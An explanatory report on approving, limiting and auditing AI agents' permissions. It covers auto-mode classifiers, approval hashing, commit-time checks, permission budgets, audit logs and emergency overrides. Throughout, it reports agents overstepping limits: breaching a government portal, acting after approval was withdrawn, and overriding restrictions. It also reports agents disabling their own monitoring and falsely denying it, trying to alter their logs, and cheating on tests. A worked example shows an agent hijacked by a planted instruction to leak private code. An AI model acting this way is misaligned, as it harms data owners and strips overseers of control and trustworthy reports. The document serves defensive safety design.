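Anthropic's earlier remedy was to ask users for approval less often. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that limits which folders the agent's commands can change and which internet addresses they can reach. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to go outside those limits. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with open access to files could alter the system and escape the network limit.

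A sandbox restricts an agent even when an attacker controls the agent, but it covers only the actions that pass through it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while the agent's file tools and outside tools run directly on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent with any network access can still leak data it can read.

Auto mode replaces the human approver with a *classifier*, here a language model that decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for most individual and team plans that August. Reading files and editing the current project need no check. For anything riskier, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent's excuses and any instructions planted in those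 files or pages from reaching the classifier directly.

A fast filter, told to block when in doubt, examines each of these actions, and a slower check reviews whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the slower check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes, the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

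In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A human approver can make the same mistake, but can also ask the user.

Auto mode still did far better than people in the study, blocking 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so having people check every command as well would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

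Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen different modes for different work.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually tries something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over. Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss, and still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves. The study suggests that people will review these changes well only if they rarely have to.

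### When the approved action is not the one that runs

Even an attentive approver can judge only what the screen shows. Many coding agents write the description that the user approves. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that an agent under an attacker's control can describe a harmful command as harmless, or get approval for one command and then run another.

Banks and makers of digital signatures addressed this problem long ago by having a trusted device display the actual payment or document, so that a compromised computer couldn't show one thing and submit another. Weng applies the same idea to agents. A program outside the agent intercepts the command, decodes any disguised parts, and shows the user what the command would do. It also calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the exact command, and stores it with the approval. If the agent submits a different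 command, the fingerprint doesn't match and the program refuses to run it.

The prototype refused all three swapped commands that Weng tried. This shows only that the comparison works, since any change to a command produces a different fingerprint. Explaining the commands was harder. Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 known ways of abusing ordinary programs and on 28,798 examples of normal use, both from public collections.

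| What the prototype did | Abusive commands | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Warned of a specific danger | 30% | About 9% |
| Asked because it could not tell what the command would do | 60% | 87% |
| Let the command through without asking | 10% | 4% |

It interrupted the user for 96% of normal commands and 90% of abusive ones, so a prompt alone was no sign of danger. The specific warnings were more useful because they appeared about three times as often for abusive commands. Weng could reduce the interruptions by trusting more programs, but every abusive command that got through used a program already on the trusted list. With this many prompts, users would probably soon approve them as carelessly as Anthropic's testers did.

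Weng's program, like an issuer, works only if the agent cannot bypass it, and Weng did not build the part that would prevent a bypass. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes giving the credential for merging code into a protected project only to the component that checks approvals.

An agent's action can differ from what was approved even when no attacker is involved. In one case from *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on simulated banking work, a manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800, asked for a new approval and transferred the larger sum before the manager answered. The manager approved it about three minutes later. The agent received no credit on the benchmark, even though its figure was apparently correct. A payment system that checked the amount against the approval would have held the transfer until the manager decided.

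Real products have had similar faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security notices about faults that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running an approved command in a different folder or sending a file to a different machine. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the notices concern one product, so the full set shows how approvals fail but not how often.

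### When circumstances change before the action

A matching fingerprint proves that the command is the same, but its effect may have changed. Suppose a user approves "delete all inactive accounts" when there are 12, and by the time the agent acts, a faulty update has marked 300 accounts as inactive. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this failure *stale consent*. It proposes starting with a trial run that shows what a risky action would do. The user can then approve deleting those 12 accounts, rather than whichever accounts are marked inactive when the command runs.

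The approval itself can also end before the agent acts. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, an agent prepares to release a new version of some software, then the owner withdraws permission. The software hasn't changed, so a check that only compares versions passes, and the release goes ahead against the owner's wishes.

Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorisation*, in which the service that carries out an action checks the approval at the moment the action takes effect. The approval must still be in force and cover that exact action, and the facts it was based on must still hold. Any earlier steps it depended on must be complete, and the agent must still be on a permitted route to the action. The check and the action happen as one indivisible step, so nobody can revoke the approval in between.

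All of these conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. An edit then makes the ticket version 8, and the manager approves the change to version 8 but later withdraws that second approval. A check that tested each condition separately would find that the first approval is live and that the second matches the current version, and it would let the change through even though there is no live approval for changing version 8.

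Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice such changes on their own by giving five models office-style tasks and telling them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The owner changed something midway. The table shows how often each agent went on to complete the task without authority.

| Model | No signal of the change | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the approval |
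|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some tasks. In 22 of the 36 cases, an agent that received no signal could not have discovered the change, so its mistake was unavoidable. In the other 14, its ordinary tools could have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authority in eight of them. The three stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked for itself. An issuer should therefore tell the agent when it withdraws a grant. The service should still check the grant, because the issuer can withdraw it after the agent last looked.

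The check also worked in a more realistic test, in which agents fixed bugs and published the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts to publish after the owner had silently revoked permission. All 12 went through without a check on the approval, and none did with it. In 11 of 12 runs with the check, the agents then followed their instructions and published to a separate test site that they had permission to use. The check also allowed all 12 attempts made while permission was still in place.

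The checking software added less than a millisecond, on average, to each complete action. Deciding what to check is harder. One policy cancelled the approval after any edit to the ticket, so agents had to start again even when someone changed a field irrelevant to the task. A looser policy would avoid that, but its designer would have to know in advance which fields matter.

If one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the data, the system can't check both in a single step. Instead, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact action, and the data service accepts it until it expires. Once the approval service issues the reservation, an owner who changes their mind can't stop the action. The reservation can be short, though. In tests where agents changed separate tickets, one second was long enough for nearly every change to complete.

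### When one approved command sets off others

A user may approve the right command under the right conditions without knowing everything it will do. Installing a software package, for example, can run scripts chosen by the package's author, and those scripts can write files or contact other computers. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares what approval records listed with what happened when the commands ran, and sorts the effects into six types, such as changing files and using the network.

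Of 111 records, 40 left out at least one type of effect. Adding general knowledge about each command, such as that installing a package writes files, reduced this to 17. Reading the project's configuration files as well reduced it to 13, all from test cases the researchers built. In 11 runs on real public projects, the number of incomplete records fell from ten to two and then to none.

Zhang and colleagues made those comparisons after the commands ran, using information that had been available beforehand. They then tested whether a program could predict the effects before a command ran and put them in the approval request. On 17 new workflows, the predictions reduced the number of missing effects from ten to three. But the program asked for an extra approval in 17 of the 18 cases it examined, including one whose workflow never ran. In nine of the 17 that did run, the simpler record would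 not have missed any type of effect.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a rule based only on the approval record cannot allow a harmless command and refuse a harmful one when the two look identical in that record. Somebody has to supply more information, or the system has to treat both as dangerous. The six types are also too broad for many decisions, since "uses the network" could mean downloading a manual or uploading customer data.

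*Shall We Approve?* (2026) avoids having to predict what a command will do by running it first. An automatic approver reads a report of what the command did, and the system keeps the result only if the approver allows it. This suits changes to files, which the system can discard, but not actions it can't undo, such as sending an email. The approver also has to look for delayed effects, such as a script set to run the next time the computer starts.

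A series of actions can be harmful even if each one is acceptable on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an agent that uses a permitted tool to send a file with an ordinary name to an approved recipient. The action is forbidden because of where the file's contents came from, which the prompt doesn't show. The paper proposes an approval screen that shows the combined effect of the agent's actions, based on a record that the agent does not write. An issuer can do something similar without asking anyone, by tracking what the agent has already had access to.

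### Elastic least privilege

*Elastic least privilege*, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed in October 2026, builds that history into the grants. It also adapts for agents the risk budgets that earlier researchers designed for people. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a small *baseline* of permissions, which it has all the time at no cost.
2. Its owner sets an *envelope*, the widest set of permissions it may request without a change of policy.
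3. The organisation's security team sets the ceiling, which no payment can get round.
4. The issuer lends each extra permission on a *lease*, which lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in the example.
5. Every minute, the agent pays for the extra permissions it holds, whether or not it is using them. Powerful permissions cost more, and so do repeated requests.
6. The payments come from a budget that refills steadily, up to a limit.
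7. The issuer takes a permission back when its lease ends or the agent returns it. If the budget runs out, the issuer takes back all the extra permissions at once.

The cost per minute is

*ρ* = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …),

with one term in the bracket for each extra permission. The power *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, such as changing who has access. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, including refused ones. In the example, an earlier request adds 0.25 at first, and the addition halves every 30 minutes.

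The multiplier *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. It equals 1 / (1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of the combination that the session already has. For the forbidden trio of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out, *s* is 1.5 when the session has one part and 3 when it has two. With all three it would be infinite, but the issuer refuses the request before the session gets the third part.

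The multiplier applies to every permission the agent holds, so adding one can make the others more expensive. An agent therefore can't save money by acquiring a dangerous combination gradually.

#### The build fix

In the first example, an agent has to repair a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so *s* begins at 1.5. The agent reads the code for six minutes to find the fault, then asks for permission to change the code. That permission gives it a way to publish information and raises *s* to 3. Six minutes later, the agent finishes the repair and returns both permissions.

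| Period | Cost per minute | Minutes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 6 | 84 |
| Whole repair | – | 12 | 93 |
| Reading and writing from the start, for the full 20 minutes | 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 | 20 | 240 |

The 1.22 is the small surcharge for having made another request six minutes earlier.

The agent uses 93 units instead of 240 and can change the code for six minutes instead of 20. Most of the reduction comes from returning the permissions early. An agent that asked for both permissions at the start but returned them after 12 minutes would have used 144 units. One that asked for write access late but kept both permissions for the full 20-minute write lease would have used nearly 290, more than the careless agent's 240.

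#### The hijacked agent

In the other example, the agent is summarising issues in a public repository when it reads a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It then asks to read another private repository every minute. The first uses 3.5 units a minute, and each further request takes more than the last. With eight repositories open, the agent is using 49.3 units a minute and doesn't have enough units to open a ninth.

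The issuer then sends the owner a single request covering 22 private repositories, all apparently needed to summarise some public issues. An owner is more likely to notice a problem in that request than in 22 separate prompts. The owner doesn't reply, the budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the issuer withdraws access to all eight.

By then the agent had been able to read each repository for between 11 and 18 minutes, probably long enough to copy everything in it. The budget limited how much the agent could read but did not prevent the theft from starting. The ceiling kept the code from getting out. The agent asked for permission to publish four minutes after its first request for private code, and again after losing access to that code, and the issuer refused both times. A larger budget would have let the agent read more repositories but not publish any of them.

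The ceiling depends on accurate information. If someone labels a tool as unable to send anything out when it can, the issuer will let the agent use it with private data. Parkinson and colleagues suggest having a language model propose the labels and a separate program check them against what the tool can do.

#### Whether agents would respond to prices

Both examples are illustrative simulations, and Parkinson and colleagues say the results are not empirical. They chose the numbers to make the scheme's behaviour easy to see and scripted the agents' actions. Nobody has yet shown that the *planner*, the part of an agent that chooses its actions, would respond to visible costs by requesting permissions later or returning them sooner. It might ignore the costs, or avoid them so strictly that it fails to finish the task.

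There is some reason to hope that a budget would influence agents, because labels showing how powerful each tool was changed their choices in experiments by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues. But the labels only described the tools, and those agents had no budget to use up. A person might also save part of a budget to avoid attracting an auditor's attention, whereas Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't fear an audit.

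One proposed experiment would test agents under four conditions: no information about privilege, an instruction to use as little privilege as possible, visible costs with no spending limit, and visible costs with an enforced budget. If the third condition worked as well as the fourth, showing agents the costs would be enough. If only the fourth worked, the benefit would come mostly from the limit.

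The limit doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In the example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at five a minute, so an agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour unless its owner adds more. A hijacked agent can still use up the budget on purpose and stop legitimate work. That is much better than a leak, and an empty budget during a simple task would alert the owner. But people who depend on the agent might well respond by raising the limit until it no longer restricts anything.

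### What expiry cannot undo

When the issuer withdrew the hijacked agent's access, the private code it had read stayed in its *context*, the text that a language model works from. The issuer still refused the second attempt to publish about a quarter of an hour later, because it takes into account everything an agent has had access to during the session. Parkinson and colleagues consider a session over only when the system discards the context, along with any saved memory and temporary copies.

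Tracking by session only approximates tracking the data itself. If the agent passes a summary to an unrelated agent, that agent's session has no record of where the summary came from. The restriction can also last too long, because it applies to everything in the session, even text unrelated to the private data. For legitimate work, Parkinson and colleagues suggest a trusted step that removes the sensitive parts and passes the rest to a new session. A new session that read the private data again would come under the same restriction.

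Expiry also comes too late to prevent quick, irreversible acts such as deleting a database, so Parkinson and colleagues would either use the ceiling to rule them out or require approval for each use. The ceiling is safer where the agent never needs the power. Anthropic similarly designed Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

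Requiring approval for each use relies again on human review, which missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Approval will work better if the agent rarely needs to ask and if the prompt shows the actual effect, such as the name of the database to be deleted and the number of records in it. The approval should cover one deletion of that database, and the database service should check it again at the moment of deletion.

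## Whether audit and emergency override can work for agents

Grants, leases and ceilings limit what an agent can reach, but they don't determine what it does with a permission it has. Hospitals have the same problem with their staff, and they try to deal with it by reviewing the log. The argument for doing the same with agents has four premises:

1. The system records what the agent does with its access.
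2. A reviewer can recognise an improper use.
3. The reviewer recognises it soon enough to matter.
4. The consequences change what the agent does later.

UCLA and Haga kept logs but hardly read them. Software can do much of the log review for agents, so the premise about consequences is the most doubtful.

### Recording what the agent did

An agent can leave a better record than a nurse does. It acts by calling tools, so a program between the agent and its tools can log the exact content of every call. If each agent has its own credential, no agent can act under another's name the way the specialist at UCLA acted under a colleague's.

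One objection is that a capable agent may tamper with the log. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. It found that agents expecting a check on their conduct looked for ways to alter their own records. The agent therefore must not be able to alter the log. Parkinson and colleagues make the log append-only, so that a program can add entries but not change them, and count it among the few components that have to be trusted in the scheme.

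An agent may also switch off the monitoring because it thinks it has permission. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, a ceiling on the agents' permissions would have helped, because no instruction could then have let them weaken the monitoring. Such a ceiling is harder to arrange when an agent maintains the computers that the monitoring runs on, so the monitoring should run on separate ones.

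The log shows what an agent did, but not why. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and reviewers have used this text to look for bad intentions, but it is becoming less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning could reveal about potential misbehaviour. Reviewers should therefore judge an agent mainly by its actions and their effects.

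### Telling misuse from ordinary work

A hospital reviewer looks for a link between the clinician and the patient. A reviewer checking an agent can compare each action with the declared subtask. If an agent asks to read one repository to find a fault and then opens a payroll file, a program can flag the mismatch immediately.

Language models can also read every entry, which no privacy officer has time to do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An AI reviewer that read the agents' code approved only one of 172 cheats. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was highly effective at detecting cheating on programming tasks in unambiguous cases.

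Many cases are ambiguous. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which Astra played chess as a test of "your ability" on a computer that had a chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of an agent's own ability as its own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five attempts. Hoang argues that the original wording could reasonably include available tools. Astra's failure to mention the program counts against that innocent reading, but a reviewer would still have had trouble proving a violation. The practical answer is to define the scope of a grant precisely enough that the agent and the reviewer will read it the same way.

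A privacy officer who can't interpret a log entry can ask the employee about it, but asking an agent is less informative. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked models about their conduct after tests in which they had tried to cheat. The models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models gave an explicit rationale in their reasoning in 72% of cheating episodes, often presenting the cheat as legitimate problem-solving. An agent's explanation can help a reviewer find an unclear rule, but it is poor evidence that the agent behaved properly.

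The number of false alarms is also a problem. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one run in a million would produce 2,000 false alerts for a company that checks two billion runs. The company can use other programs to sort the alerts, but someone still has to investigate the ones those programs can't resolve.

### How long recognition took in 2026

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than the company's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the Australian government, the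 agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a retrospective review | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency's inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
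| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The Australian prime minister said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). A faster detector would have shortened only the first 54 days. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell the agency, and its email went unread for almost 36 hours. During those 83 days, anyone else who discovered the vulnerability could also have used it.

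Anthropic had a similar delay. In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Another case from July shows that disclosure can be faster. During a test by the AI Security Institute, two models took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, some of which deceived people on GitHub. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that by 4 August the institute had worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with.

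After-the-fact review can't stop an agent that needs only seconds to do harm, but it can prevent repeats and let the people affected protect themselves. Suppose a company runs an agent 500 times a day, and the agent misuses its access in one run out of 1,000. The company can expect 27 cases of misuse if nobody notices for 54 days, but only one or two if somebody notices the first and withdraws the permission that day. Prompt review is worth more for agents than for one employee, because a fault in the model can recur wherever the company uses it.

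### Whether an agent fears an audit

Elastic least privilege relies on an enforced budget because, as Parkinson and colleagues put it, "an agent has no fear of audit".

Punishment doesn't seem to deter agents, since an agent has no job to lose and can't go to prison. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, punishing the agent doesn't harm the attacker. Many agents also start each session without any memory of the last, so a reprimand in one session may have no effect on the next.

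Agents also tend to misuse access for different reasons than people do. An agent is usually trying to finish its task or following instructions that someone has planted, whereas a person might want to look up an ex-wife or sell a record to a newspaper. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models concealed their abilities or pretended to share their trainers' aims.

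But agents do react when they expect a check. The agents in METR's investigation tried to defeat the check they expected because it could keep them from getting a good score. Telling an agent that someone will review its work may encourage concealment, unless the agent can't tamper with the log and has an acceptable way to report that it can't finish the task.

Vaid's experiments, with 20,111 agents, show how agents respond when a reviewer rejects a teammate's work. Agents could see a record of their teammates' work, marked accepted or rejected. After the AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in the record, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone in another experiment. In a separate test, 96% copied a cheat that the record marked as accepted. This fell to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, though the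 record still showed agents how to pass the faulty test.

Hospitals can discourage snooping by telling staff about the cases they have caught, but showing AI agents a detailed log of past misuse may spread it. Giving agents the rule without the example is safer. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents who cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 61 of 80 cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

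Like the warning emails to hospital staff, these messages explained a rule, and they probably worked without fear of a penalty. A warning worked much less well after the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents cheating anyway. Reviewers therefore need to catch misuse before other agents see it treated as normal.

These effects may not last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). A new session may remove a bad habit, but it would presumably also remove a lesson unless someone adds it to the agent's instructions.

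Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

### What review can do instead

Even if penalties don't deter agents, people can still respond to a review by withdrawing access, correcting the model, or holding the organisation that runs the agent to account.

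Withdrawing access works whether or not the agent cares about losing it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. An organisation can remove a permission from every copy of an agent at once, whereas a hospital could not do the same to all its nurses and stay open. Withdrawing access also stops legitimate work, so a reviewer should remove only the permission involved.

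Reviewers can also close the route that the agent used. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed. This implies that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Such changes are more effective than most penalties for people, and reviewers don't need to find out why the agent cheated.

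#### Correcting the model

The developer can also train a model not to repeat the misconduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this works in new situations. Anthropic researchers used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of them on average. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples.

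| Training examples | Bad conduct in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The model behaves properly in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, but the model also discusses its values and reasons | About 3% |
| A set of those nearly three times as large | About 1% |
| The model advises people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Showing the model the right action helped little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped much more. Examples in which the model gave advice but took no action worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

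Training on cases like the test improved test results but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits that used different situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later models without this training.

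A developer that trains a model on every incident its reviewers find may therefore stop seeing incidents of that kind while similar misconduct continues elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A developer should keep some incidents out of training, preferably of a different kind from those it trains on, and use them to check whether the correction extends beyond the training incidents.

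Anthropic was testing its own older models on fictional dilemmas, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents misuse access. But correcting agents has an advantage over disciplining nurses one at a time, because retraining a model changes every agent that uses the new version. Most hospitals and companies can't retrain the models they use, but they can report incidents to the developer and clarify the agent's instructions in the meantime. Clearer instructions were enough to change Astra's behaviour in Hoang's chess test.

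#### Holding the organisation to account

The organisation that runs an agent can lose money and customers, so ordinary deterrence applies to it. The Dutch regulator fined Haga for failing to check its logs, and a regulator could also fine a company for failing to review its agents.

But the chance of getting caught is low if companies decide for themselves what to disclose. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover incidents like OpenAI's. OpenAI said it was developing a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. Calcalist quotes the company as saying that the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misconduct found in training, evaluation and use. The Australian government set up a taskforce after the Medicare breach and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

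It also needs to be clear which organisation is responsible for reviewing and reporting an agent's actions. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data. They were taking part in an alignment evaluation by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The model's developer, Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI might each have expected one of the others to notice. The responsibility should fall on the organisation that runs the agent, because it has the logs and can stop the agent.

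### How far restraint varies between models

An organisation can also choose a more restrained model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

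| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom results is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Models from the same developer also differ widely, so an organisation should check the results for the exact version it uses, and do so again when it upgrades.

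Cheating on tasks is only a rough proxy for misusing access, because an agent could do one without the other. Some of Gray Swan's scenarios are close to access misuse. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. But cheating also includes tampering with a scoring program, which may not involve anyone else's data. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 unverified user reports, counts unauthorised access (6.6% of reports) separately from this kind of cheating (6.0%).

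The AI Security Institute's definition of cheating is closer to misuse of access. It counts any out-of-scope or banned action that the agent uses as a shortcut to the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, including 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. Tests of hacking skill like these probably lead to more rule-breaking than office work does. According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that training, including alignment training, strongly affects how much a model cheats, and that capability alone doesn't explain the cheating.

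A low cheating rate can also rise when circumstances change. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated more often on harder versions. In Vaid's experiments, one model's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% after it saw a single cheat accepted.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) presents the view that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. That is reasonable for models at the bottom of the table, since an agent that cheats in half of its ordinary tasks shouldn't be trusted with patient records. A low rate is weaker evidence because it shows only that the agent behaved well in those 25 scenarios. Even if a rate of 0.8% did carry over to access, an agent performing 1,000 tasks a day would misuse its access about eight times a day.

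### A night-time outage

An emergency override depends on the user's restraint more than any other kind of grant does. It makes sense for doctors because they can recognise an emergency, and an agent might be able to as well, at least when the emergency is in a computer system.

Suppose an agent watches the hospital's records server overnight and has permission to read its status but not to change anything. At three in the morning, a new configuration file stops the server from accepting connections. The previous version worked, and the agent could restore it in a minute. It calls the administrator on duty, then the deputy, and neither answers. Nobody else will be available until seven.

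Suppose the outage does 10 units of harm an hour, so refusing the agent does 40. If the agent is wrong and the old file doesn't help, someone puts the new one back in the morning, and the mistake does perhaps 2 units of harm. By the rule for weighing misuse against refusal, allowing the override is better than barring it unless more than 40/42, or about 95%, of its uses are improper. If the override also let the agent delete the database, which would do 1,000 units of harm, the threshold would fall to about 4%. The case for the override therefore depends much more on the fix being limited and reversible than on the agent's judgement.

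If a designer can foresee this outage, the issuer can be set up to check that the server has been down for ten minutes and that neither administrator has answered, then give the agent temporary permission to restore the last working file. This is just-in-time elevation with an automatic approver, and it is safer than letting the agent declare an emergency because a hijacked agent can't invent the outage. An override is useful only for emergencies that the issuer can't verify, which are also the ones where the agent's judgement matters most.

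### A refusal that was not a fault

An agent might have to finish a report on emergency admissions by 8 a.m. Overnight, the records system denies it access to the records of patients on the psychiatric ward. The ward's manager had withdrawn that access the day before because the report didn't need names or diagnoses. The agent has no information about that decision, only about its incomplete report and the close deadline.

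If the agent has an override, it can enter "urgent: hospital report incomplete, no administrator available" and open 900 records. The reason is true and the log is complete and accurate, but a reviewer doesn't read it until nine. By then the diagnoses are in the agent's context and perhaps in a report that 40 people have received. The agent has treated the manager's decision as an obstacle and used the override to get around it.

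There is evidence that agents make this kind of mistake. The agent that breached the Medicare portal had just failed to get non-public data from another government body. Anthropic found that in most of its cases of unintended actions on real websites, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Over-eagerness was the most common complaint in Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection, at 43.4% of reports. The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* uses the term for agents that do what the user wants to the point of overriding permissions or safeguards. People who post complaints aren't a representative sample, but an override would make this pattern worse.

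Offering agents an override might encourage them to use it. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. Telling an agent that it "may override refusals in an emergency" could have a similar effect.

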